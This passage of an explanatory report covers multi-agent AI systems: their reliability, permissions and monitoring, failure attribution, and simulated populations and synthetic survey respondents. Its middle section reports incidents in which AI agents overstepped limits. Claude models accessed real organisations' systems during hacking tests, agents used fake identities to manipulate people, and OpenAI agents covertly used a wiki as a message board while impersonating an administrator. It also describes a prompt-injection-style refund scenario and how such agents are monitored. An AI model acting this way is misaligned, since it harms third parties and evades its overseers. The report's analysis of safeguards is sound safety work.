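Better evidence reduced failures much more than adding agents did. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

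Groups whose agents all ran on the same model communicated more smoothly than mixed groups but had more trouble recovering from errors. Pitre and colleagues suggest that such agents share blind spots, like the reviewer who catches only 20% of errors. Their agents ran on open-weight models, some very small, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest current systems. The experiments also concern debates with a definite answer. A programming team can run its code between rounds, which gives it evidence that a group discussing an ethical question does not have.

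### How far the work can be relied on

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides some of the most direct figures on how often agents finish real work. It covers tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give to coding agents, whether one agent does the work or several. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

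The November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents succeeded without intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

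As The Rundown AI notes, the mix of tasks changed over the period, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate while the models improved. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If uncertain tasks fail more often than clear ones, excluding them would make the agents look more reliable than they are.

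An unaided success rate of 46% is very useful if a researcher can quickly tell which results are sound, but much less so if checking a result takes as long as producing it. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report from OpenAI and academic partners in which agents updated and sped up ageing scientific programs, while much of the human work shifted from writing code to verifying the results.

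### What tests and proof checkers settle

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If an appointment-booking program rejects a tester's double booking, it has handled that case, but it might still fail when a third patient cancels at the same moment. More tests cover more cases, but most programs have too many possible sequences of events to test them all.

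Tests also leave out whatever their author did not think to measure. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites, but the code it produced with every optimisation switched on ran less efficiently than GCC's code with all of them switched off. The compiler also relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that stage was too large. Carlini, who used to test companies' software for security holes, warned that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

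A proof checker, such as Lean, gives a stronger guarantee. It is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. To use one on the booking program, the team would describe the program precisely and prove, for instance, that no sequence of requests can give two patients the same slot. A successful proof covers every sequence, including those no tester would think of. The checker also doesn't share the workers' blind spots, because it applies the same rules however convincing an argument sounds. It would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, as in the withdrawn manuscripts.

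Someone must still decide what to prove. The team could prove that the program lets patients cancel exactly when today's date is before the appointment date. The checker would accept the proof, and the dentist would still have an empty chair on Tuesday afternoon. Tests have the same weakness if the tester writes them from the product manager's document, because they then check the program only against that document. Mathematicians face a similar risk when they translate a theorem into a checker's language, since a mistake in the translation can leave them with a valid proof of a slightly different theorem.

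A second agent could write tests from the practice's original request without seeing the requirements document. If it took "a day" to mean 24 hours, its tests would fail and expose the ambiguity. If it ran on the same model as the product manager, though, it might well make the same mistake.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* therefore argues for keeping human judgment in the system at three places, which correspond to the groups in MAST: the instructions each agent receives, the hand-overs, and the criteria for accepting the finished work. For the cancellation rule, human judgment is easiest to apply at the start. Before anyone writes code, the product manager can ask the practice whether a patient with a four o'clock appointment on Tuesday may cancel at five on Monday, which the receptionist can answer without reading any code.

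## Permissions, monitoring and responsibility in agent teams

A team of agents can delete a medical practice's patient list while writing a booking program for it, and the program can still pass every test, because the tests check only the finished product. Agents change files, log in to accounts, send messages and spend money while they work, and any of these actions can do harm even if the user gets exactly what they asked for. The danger is greater when a team runs part of a business, because many of its actions then affect real people immediately.

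### A refund passes through two agents

Suppose the dental practice now uses a team of agents to manage its calendar. A dentist falls ill, and the receptionist types, "Move Thursday's 12 patients to other days, refund the £20 deposit of anyone who would rather cancel, and ask me before refunding anything else." A coordinator, the agent that receives the request and divides up the work, hands the refunds to a sub-agent that can use the practice's payment system. The sub-agent now has delegated authority, meaning that the receptionist's authority to pay out the practice's money has passed to it through the coordinator.

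The coordinator shortens the request, because the sub-agent needs only its own part. It writes, "Handle refunds for Thursday's patients. Their replies are in the inbox." This leaves out the £20 limit and the instruction to ask first, so the sub-agent can't follow either.

The same hand-over also widens authority beyond what the receptionist approved, which was at most 12 refunds of £20, or £240 in total. The payment system has no record of that approval and checks only the practice's access key, which allows a refund of any payment from the past year. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with less authority can get it to misuse its own.

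The sub-agent then opens the patients' replies. One patient agrees to cancel and adds that the practice should refund the £450 she paid for a crown in the spring. A receptionist would treat this as a request to grant or refuse, but a language model reads the coordinator's message and the patient's email as one body of text and may treat a sentence in the email as another instruction. The sub-agent makes this mistake and refunds the £450. Planting such a sentence on purpose is an attack called prompt injection, though this patient was only asking for a refund.

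The coordinator accurately reports that nine patients now have new appointments and three have their deposits back, so the receptionist has no reason to look further until the bank statement arrives. *A Survey on AgentOps* would class much of this as an inter-agent anomaly, a category that includes failures of communication, trust and security between agents. It also warns that a run can finish successfully and still contain an anomaly.

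### Limits on what agents can do

Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, is to give each program only the access its job requires. The practice could replace the general access key with a refund tool that accepts only Thursday's 12 appointments and pays at most £20 for each. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the coordinator or a patient writes. The team could still refund all 12 deposits when only three patients had cancelled, but that mistake would cost £180 instead of £450.

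Least privilege requires someone to work out beforehand what access the job needs. If one patient paid a £30 deposit for a long appointment and nobody allowed for this when setting up the tool, it will block the refund and the work will stop. After a few such interruptions, the practice may well restore the general key to save trouble.

Another safeguard is to have a person approve an action before the agent takes it. Approval is most useful for steps that can't be reversed, such as a payment or an email to a patient. The receptionist did ask for this, but her rule was only a sentence in a prompt, and the coordinator dropped it when shortening the request. If the payment system held every refund above £20 until she clicked a button, the rule wouldn't depend on agents passing it on. Checking refunds would take her time, though, and someone who has approved 40 correct ones probably won't read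 the 41st very carefully, especially if the screen shows the patient's name but not the amount.

The practice could also let the team work in a separate environment, such as a copy of the calendar with invented patients and no link to real payments. This keeps mistakes, even ones nobody predicted, out of the real system. But a copy always differs somewhat from the original, so some faults appear only when the team starts work on the real system.

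The separation between simulations and real systems can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to be careful, so wrongly telling it that it is in one may be worse than telling it nothing.

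The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in its own trials of Claude Mythos 5, where the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. In both sets of tests, the testers were measuring a model's hacking skill, not how a team works, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in Anthropic's released products. The results therefore show that an agent can do harm while pursuing an assigned task, but not how often ordinary teams do so.

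A log records what each agent wrote and did and, ideally, which request each action served and who authorised it. A log doesn't prevent anything by itself, but without one the practice could not trace the missing £450 to a patient's email. Logs take up storage and create a second copy of patients' private details, but their biggest drawback is usually the time it takes to read them.

Anthropic found the first three of its incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company did not discover a fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of subagents. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about one in 50, for Claude to review.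 The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Human staff could not read that many transcripts, so confidence in this result depends on how well one Claude model judges the behaviour of others.

Finally, people need to be able to stop a team and undo its work. Stopping several agents is harder than stopping one. If the receptionist halts only the coordinator, the sub-agent may keep issuing refunds it has already been assigned, and some patients may have lost their old appointments without getting new ones. The practice needs backups to restore yesterday's calendar, and even with them it can't recover the £450 without the patient's cooperation. A simple remedy is for the payment system to hold all refunds until the evening. The receptionist could then cancel a mistaken one during the day, though every patient would wait longer for their money.

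### Finding the agent and the step

Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent caused a bad result, and at which step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, look for the "decisive error", the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This error can come long before anyone sees a problem, so *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the final symptom, the step at which the failure becomes visible.

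More than one step may pass the test. The sub-agent would presumably have asked first if the coordinator had passed on the order to do so, and the money would also have been safe if the sub-agent had ignored the patient's demand. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a single failed run can contain several such steps. Wang and colleagues' definition selects the earliest, which here is the coordinator's message.

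The benchmark *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the first step after which every possible continuation fails. The sub-agent could have declined to make the refund until it went through, so under this definition the sub-agent is at fault. Both definitions are reasonable, but they lead to different agents being blamed for the same loss.

Researchers usually report both step accuracy, which is how often a method picks the exact step, and agent accuracy, which is how often it picks a step by the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes agent accuracy as the coarser measure, because one agent may act many times in a run, and adds that the two scores don't always rise and fall together. Agent accuracy can also overstate how well a method works when the team is small, since guessing at random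 between a coordinator and a single sub-agent would be right half the time.

Who&When is a widely used dataset for this task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes it as 184 failed runs by two agent systems, CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, both running on GPT-4o, with the decisive step marked in each run. According to Wang and colleagues, the leading methods among those first tested on it found the right step about 15% of the time in runs of ten steps and almost never in runs of nearly 100. A random guess among ten steps would be right 10% of the time.

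Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because language models tend to pick out conspicuous but harmless slips, such as a badly formatted answer that a later check would repair, and because the models reason less well as the log gets longer. The team designed its method, DCFA, to address both problems without extra training.

1. A language model lists the suspicious steps in the log, without yet deciding which one matters.
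2. It builds a graph of how steps depend on one another. It links an earlier step to a later one only if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
3. It uses the graph and the whole log to make a first guess at the decisive error.
4. It writes a corrected version of the run, joins the corrected beginning to the original ending at different points, and estimates how each combination would have turned out. Working forwards and backwards from the first guess, it looks for the correction that matters most.

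In tests with six language models on Who&When, DCFA's step accuracy was up to 8.27% better than that of the best earlier methods. This comparison doesn't show how often DCFA is right. The method is also given the correct answer to the task, which an investigator in a real business may not have. It uses a language model to predict whether a correction would work and never reruns the team to check.

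Other researchers have concentrated on efficiency. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a lightweight method that generates no text. On the same dataset, it found the decisive step more accurately than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. A company could more easily run such a tool on every failed job.

Neither tool would help the dental practice much. Wang and colleagues define a failed run as one whose final output differs from the correct one, and the refund team's final report was correct. The methods also can only identify steps in the log as faults, so they would miss the overly powerful access key, although that is probably the easiest fault for the practice to fix.

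### Blaming the model or the set-up

Anthropic faced a similar question after its hacking tests. In a letter to Congress, it described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the models had the wrong goals. It later walked the letter back. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the letter in a list of criticisms, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in a reply that the company could have handled the matter better (both reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

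Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) gives a fuller explanation that also covers the British tests. It blames a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. This explanation is more convincing than the letter's. A correct network setting would have prevented the four incidents, but so would a model that stopped when it saw signs of a real system, so both were causes by the test researchers use for decisive errors. Fixing only the network would leave the model just as willing to take harmful actions the next time someone made a mistake with the settings.

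Finding the cause of a loss doesn't settle who should bear it. The sub-agent can't repay the £450. The practice issued the access key, another company may have designed the coordinator, and a third may have trained the model. A record of who granted each permission, and for what purpose, would help more in dividing responsibility among them than knowing which step was decisive.

### An old wiki as a message board

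In the clearest public case involving several agents, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together, as Moody reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). On May 26, they began making some edits under the name of one of the site's administrators, partly by creating an account whose name looked the same. Their reasons are unknown. The incident became public in early September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for many months.

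The wiki shows why monitoring agents one at a time isn't enough. In a single agent's log, an edit to an obscure website might look like a harmless part of the task. The joint activity becomes obvious only when someone compares several logs and sees that the agents were reading one another's messages. Read-only web access would have blocked this channel if the restriction had held, but it would also have prevented agents from filling in forms and doing much other legitimate work online.

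Moody objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides more important issues. He counts the wiki among three major incidents in which agents evaded containment. The British tests are another of the three, but that description is too strong for them because the testers had enabled internet access. The agents' behaviour there was still similar in that they created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people.

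### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also runs agents on its own work, where they may have access to valuable code and computing power. The safeguards listed for this internal use in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include sandboxes, reviews of code changes, classifiers that can block an action, and automated monitoring that reads transcripts afterwards. The report rates the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic also disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

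METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions.

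According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk is low. That agreement is weak evidence that the monitoring works. Reviewers who see only a company's own account can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they would need the agents' transcripts and the monitoring tools to check whether the monitoring catches what it should.

Jurkovic and colleagues had less access to information than independent evaluators get under arrangements that Anthropic announced after METR had taken on the review. They expect their future reviews to have different terms.

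## How a simulated population is built and run

The agents in a simulated population rarely need access to anything valuable, because their actions change only a simulated world. The designer's main job is to decide whom the agents represent, what they remember, whom they meet and what happens when they act. For the transport authority's 500 commuters, the steps might look like this.

1. The researcher chooses the target, here the people who travel into the city between seven and nine on weekdays, and the quantity to measure.
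2. She writes the personas, or derives them from data such as a travel survey.
3. She gives each agent a memory, perhaps of its last five journeys.
4. She sets who meets whom. The commuters affect one another through crowding, but she could also add colleagues who discuss the fare.
5. Each agent reads its situation and chooses an action.
6. Ordinary code updates the environment, such as how full each train was. Steps 5 and 6 repeat for every simulated day.
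7. The code adds up the choices to produce the results table.

Early design choices limit later ones. For example, if the list of actions leaves out working from home, no simulated commuter will work from home, however realistic the personas are.

### Invented and derived personas

The quickest way to get personas is to have a language model invent them. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) does this in SimReddit, a tool for people planning an online forum. The designer describes the forum's purpose, its rules and about ten typical members. GPT-3 expands these into 1,000 personas, then writes their posts and replies. One simulated forum, for researchers facing a deadline, produced a lot of encouragement but also trolling, so its designer could add a rule about kindness before any real person joined.

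Invented personas suit this purpose because the designer only wants to see what might happen. They are a poor basis for estimating how often it would happen, since the mix of members depends largely on the ten examples. Personas used for such estimates should come from data. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws personas from surveys and census data, places from real maps, and social ties from real networks.

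### The town of 25 agents

The best-known simulated population is Smallville, a small town built by much the same group that made SimReddit. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) wrote one paragraph about each of its 25 residents. John Lin, for example, is a pharmacist who loves to help people, lives with his wife and son, and knows some neighbours only by name. The software splits his paragraph into statements, which become his first memories.

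The town then runs in a loop. A server records where each agent is, what it is doing and which object it is using. At every step, the server sends each agent a description of whatever is within sight, and the agent stores these observations. The language model then decides whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. For example, if John sees his son walking in the garden, he might ask about the music his son is composing. The model writes their conversation from each one's memories of the other. The server records the results before the next step begins.

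An agent soon has more memories than the 2023 model could read at once, so the software scores them and retrieves the best:

score = *a* × recency + *b* × importance + *c* × relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of *h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory forms, such as 2 for tidying a room or 8 for asking someone out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The software rescales each component so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*, to 1.

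When asked about a Valentine's Day party, an agent called Tom wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the local election there with Isabella, the host. The formula can produce this kind of lapse. Suppose Tom has only three memories, with the invented values below. Arrows show the rescaling.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
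| Isabella mentioned the party | 24 | 0.887 → 0 | 4 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 1 | 1.50 |
| Tom agreed to discuss the election there | 4 | 0.980 → 0.86 | 6 → 1 | 0.65 → 0.75 | 2.61 |
| Tom stacked some shelves | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, it includes the planned discussion and leaves out the news of the party, even though the news is more relevant to the question. A day lowers the raw recency value by only 11%, but rescaling across these three memories moves it to the bottom of the scale. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so a memory that the software skips becomes harder to retrieve next time.

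### Reflection, planning and the party

Retrieval alone leaves agents with a shallow view of their lives. When Park and colleagues asked a simulated student called Klaus whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he saw often but barely knew. They therefore added reflection, which ran whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, two or three times a day. The model read the agent's 100 latest memories and proposed three questions about them. The software then retrieved memories relevant to each question, and the model drew conclusions from them, citing the memories that supported each one. These conclusions were stored as memories too, so later reflections could build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

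Without a plan, an agent that decides from moment to moment may eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. Each morning, the model outlines the agent's day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and the hours into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. If the agent reacts to something, the model rewrites the plan from that point.

Park and colleagues gave Isabella the idea of holding the party and gave Maria a crush on Klaus, then let the town run for two simulated days. Isabella invited customers at her café. Maria helped her decorate it and asked Klaus to come. Besides Isabella, 12 agents heard about the party, and five of them came. Of the rest, three said they were too busy, and four said they were interested but had never put the party in their plans. The researchers checked each agent's claim to know about the party against its memories and found none made up.

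The run shows that news and plans can pass between agents without a script. In a separate test, a hundred human judges found the agents' interview answers more believable than answers written by crowdworkers who played the same characters.

### A social network, an economy and a film service

In a social network, it matters who follows whom. *S³* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) searched real social media posts for keywords, turned the users who wrote them into agents and kept the links between them. Its simulation of gender-discrimination news has 8,563 users and 25,656 links, and the one about nuclear energy has 17,945 users and 77,435 links. The data lacked the users' ages, genders and occupations, so language models guessed these parts of their personas from posts and personal descriptions. In tests on other datasets, the models guessed gender correctly 71% of the time and were off on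 age by an average of 7.5 years.

When a post reaches an agent in S³, the language model updates the agent's emotion (calm, moderate or intense) and its attitude (for or against). The model then chooses whether the agent forwards the post, writes a new one or does nothing. Anything the agent posts goes to its followers. The agent's memory ranks posts by how recent they are, how well they suit its interests and who sent them. At each step, the researchers count how many users have heard the news and how they feel about it.

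A simulated economy can run without any conversation between agents. *EconAgent* (Li, Gao et al., 2023) simulated 100 households for 20 years, each making one decision a month. One prompt describes Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete who can expect $84,144.58 this month if he works, and lists his taxes, his savings, the price of goods and the interest rate. The model returns two numbers between 0 and 1, one for his willingness to work and one for the share of his money he will spend. Every quarter, it also writes a reflection on how the economy is changing.

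Ordinary code does the rest. It draws a random number to decide whether Adam works, pays him for 168 hours if he does, taxes him at 2018 US federal rates and divides the revenue equally among the households. It also adjusts prices and wages. If households want 100 units of goods and only 80 are in stock, the 20% shortage raises the price by a random amount of up to 2% and wages by up to 1%. A household that stops working therefore affects all the others by leaving fewer goods in stock.

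Agents that simulate the users of a recommender system need tastes more than they need neighbours. In *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the 1,000 agents of Agent4Rec from MovieLens, a collection of real people's film ratings. They had ChatGPT summarise each person's taste from 25 films picked at random from that person's history. They also used the ratings to calculate how many films each person watches, how far their ratings differ from the average and how many genres they watch. They left out age, gender and occupation, which Gao and colleagues had inferred, because viewing history is a better guide to taste.

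Each agent sees four films on a page and decides which to watch and how to rate them. It remembers what it watched and how satisfied and tired it felt, and uses these memories to decide whether to turn the page or leave. It leaves after five pages at most, then rates the service out of 10. The agents gave random recommendations an average of 2.93 and the best algorithm 3.85. That ranking is plausible, but the scores are so low that they probably shouldn't be taken as forecasts of real users' ratings.

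### What the model decides and what the rules decide

Readers of a simulation's results need to know which parts came from the language model. In SimReddit, GPT-3 writes the replies, but the program chooses at random whether to add another reply to a conversation. The average probability is 0.65, which gives a post just under two replies on average. The length of an argument in SimReddit therefore isn't evidence of how long people would argue.

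Li and colleagues reported that their simulated economy, EconAgent, reproduced two regularities that the older models they tested did not: output grows more slowly when unemployment rises (Okun's law), and wages grow more slowly when unemployment is high (the Phillips curve). Itkin (2026) rebuilt the economy in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* and found that Okun's law appears even when the households' decisions contain no economic behaviour. This is because the simulation calculates output as the number of households at work multiplied by 168 hours and a fixed productivity, so if unemployment rises from 4% to 8%, output must fall by about 4%.

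The Phillips curve did depend on how the households behaved, and Itkin traced it to the model's reasoning step. That makes it the more interesting result but also a less secure one, because *Shachi* (2025) found that the economy develops differently when another language model runs the households. Itkin's check takes little enough effort to use in any simulation. Before attributing a pattern to the agents, the researcher replaces their decisions with ones that have no behavioural content and sees whether the pattern remains.

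The commuter simulation uses rules for arithmetic, and rules are usually best for physical facts too. In Smallville, the model also determined the state of objects, such as whether a coffee machine was brewing, and it sometimes got physical facts wrong. Agents walked into shops after closing time and into an occupied bathroom meant for one person. Park and colleagues suggest describing such places more clearly, but a rule that locks the door would be more reliable.

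*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* uses language models for institutions such as AI developers and a regulator, and rules for the 51 groups of consumers, which is almost the opposite of EconAgent's division. The simulation can also run on rules alone. The researchers use those cheaper runs for statistical claims, and the language-model runs mainly to study the institutions' reasons. ABSClaw, by He and colleagues, builds every simulation from 26 basic operations, such as sending a message or transferring money, and only one of them uses a language model to make a decision.

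### From hundreds of agents to a billion

Two simulated days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars and took several days to run. Prices have since fallen steeply, but the number of model calls still grows with the population. Simulating the 500 commuters for 20 days takes 10,000 decisions, and simulating five million commuters would take 100 million. Most simulations still have between a few hundred and a thousand agents, according to *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), and those with over a million remain rare.

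A simulation can make fewer language-model calls by querying the model about types of people instead of individuals. *Large Population Models* (2025) describes a method that sorts a population into archetypes, queries the model several times about each, and draws every individual's action from the answers. For example, if nurses with early shifts take the earlier train in 3 of 10 replies, each such nurse takes it with a probability of 30%. The number of calls then depends on the number of archetypes, not the size of the population. But nurses of the same type differ only by chance, and one who missed yesterday's train is no more cautious today unless the researcher creates a separate type for nurses who missed it. *GenWorld* (2026) warns that archetypes can reduce both the differences between individuals and their ability to adapt. *GA-S³* (2025) makes a similar trade-off by having one agent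 represent a whole group of social media users.

Another method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate the large one. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) used it to simulate how opinions spread through a billion agents. The personas came from 10,000 profiles in the World Values Survey, so about 100,000 agents shared each profile. Each agent agreed, disagreed or was neutral about a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". A small neural network, trained on a language model's answers, predicted most of the changes in opinion.

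Guan and colleagues tested the small network in a simulation of 10,000 connected agents, using it to replace 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the language-model calls. Opinions followed similar paths each time. This shows that the small network imitates the large model well, including any mistakes the large model makes about people. Adding more agents doesn't correct those mistakes either. Five runs with a billion agents differed by at most 0.006% of the average, but only because chance variations cancel out in such a large population.

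Distillation also loses the agents' words and reasons, because the small network outputs only an opinion. *APS* (2026) notes that a new model, prompt, population or topic generally requires retraining the network. The version of distillation it tested learned from eight million language-model answers before it could simulate ten million agents.

Itkin goes furthest, replacing each EconAgent household with a formula whose 12 adjustable numbers are fitted to a language model's answers. Whether this works depends mainly on what the agents perceive. If they all react to one figure, such as national inflation, the error shrinks with the square root of the population, so using 100 times as many agents cuts it to a tenth. If they react to their neighbours, the average agent is a poor substitute, and adding agents doesn't remove the error.

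Averages can mislead even without neighbours. Suppose half the trains are 60% full, half are completely full, and commuters change trains only when theirs is over 90% full. The average train is 80% full, so a formula based on the average predicts that nobody will change, but the passengers on the full trains will. Itkin found an error of this kind in the households' decisions about work. When each household had a slightly different impression of the economy, the error was no smaller with 3,200 households than with 100.

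### Agents that answer alone

Suppose the transport researcher asks each of the 500 simulated commuters once whether it would take an earlier train if the fare rose, and 100 say yes. The agents are then synthetic respondents, which answer survey questions in place of people. They can answer in any order, and removing one doesn't change the others' answers. In the 20-day simulation, the same 100 agents would crowd the earlier train, and some might return to their usual one by the third morning. The survey can't show this because no respondent sees what the others chose.

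Interaction also changes what counts as a repetition. The survey yields 500 separate answers, although they all come from one model and may share a bias. The simulation yields one history of one city, so the researcher has to rerun the whole simulation to find out how much of that history was due to chance. SimReddit can regenerate a conversation or an entire forum to show how else it might have gone.

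Errors can also spread between agents in a simulated population, whereas a synthetic respondent's error is just one wrong answer. In an interview, Isabella correctly said that an agent called Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. If she had told a customer in the café, the false claim could have spread through the town.

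Agent4Rec can run its agents independently or let them affect one another through the recommender. With a fixed recommender, the agents browse separately, producing 1,000 independent visits. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues retrained the recommender after each of four rounds on what the agents had watched, and the recommendations narrowed to fewer genres. Because this type of recommender learns from all the agents' viewing at once, one agent's choice of film could change what another saw, although the two never exchanged a message.

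## Whether synthetic respondents answer as real people do

Synthetic respondents are the easiest simulated people to check, because a researcher can ask real people the same questions and compare the answers. The closest comparison uses a digital twin, a synthetic respondent built from data about one real person. If a commuter's twin predicts that she would take an earlier train, the researcher can ask the commuter whether she would.

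### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

The best-known favourable result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), led by the same researcher as Smallville. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and their views on current issues. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. To simulate a participant, the software put the whole interview transcript into the model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

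On the General Social Survey, the agents chose the participant's own answer 68.85% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about 27% of the time. People are not perfectly consistent either. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answer 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second:

68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

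The often-quoted 85% therefore means that the agents predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not that 85% of the answers were right. Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since nobody should expect an agent to predict an answer that the person would change in that time. But the ratio does not show how much the interview contributed, since agents that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on the same scale.

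In a 2026 revision of the study, Park and colleagues repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and included a simpler benchmark.

| Source of the predicted answer | Matches with the participant's answer |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Agent given demographic details | 60.4% |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
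| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on the scale that produced the 85% figure. Demographic details add only one percentage point to that score. The interview adds ten, which is half the distance to the participants' own consistency, and the interview and survey together cover two-thirds of it. These fractions are a better measure than the 85% of how well the agents capture individual differences.

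Some of the gain comes from answers that participants had already given in passing. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, even though the researchers had removed questions that closely duplicated the interviewer's. For about four in ten, the model had evidence from the interview it could reason from. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy by only about two points, so a much shorter interview might do nearly as well.

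The agents did worse on the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share, or how far to trust a stranger with it. None of the prompted agents predicted the choices more closely than guessing the average choice for everyone, and the interviews did not help. The agents tended to act like the self-interested players in economics textbooks. The transport authority could run into the same problem, because it wants to know what passengers will do when a train costs more, as well as what they think of the fare.

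In a 2025 position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues argued that the known problems with such simulations are tractable and that researchers can already use them for pilot and exploratory studies. This support is not fully independent of the interview study, because Michael Bernstein is an author of both papers. Bernstein, Park and a third author of the interview study also founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They designed the interview study and did its first analyses before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

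### A correct total made of two wrong groups

Suppose half of the city's commuters work fixed shifts and half have flexible hours. In a real poll, 40% of the shift workers and 60% of the flexible workers support the new fare. In the simulation, the figures are 20% and 80%. Since the groups are equal in size, total support is 50% in both the poll and the simulation.

The simulation matches the real total but widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 60. The authority would miss this if it checked only the total, and someone who relied on the simulation might expect a bitter conflict over a fairly mild disagreement. The total also becomes wrong when the mix of commuters changes. In a district where 80% of commuters have flexible hours, real support would be 56%, but the simulation would give 68%.

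An error like this can arise even when a model makes the best possible prediction for each person. If six in ten flexible workers support the fare and the model has no other information about them, its best prediction for each is "support". It will be right 60% of the time, more often than any other strategy would be, but the simulated group will be unanimous. A model can therefore get better at predicting individuals while getting worse at reproducing the spread of opinion in a group, or the reverse.

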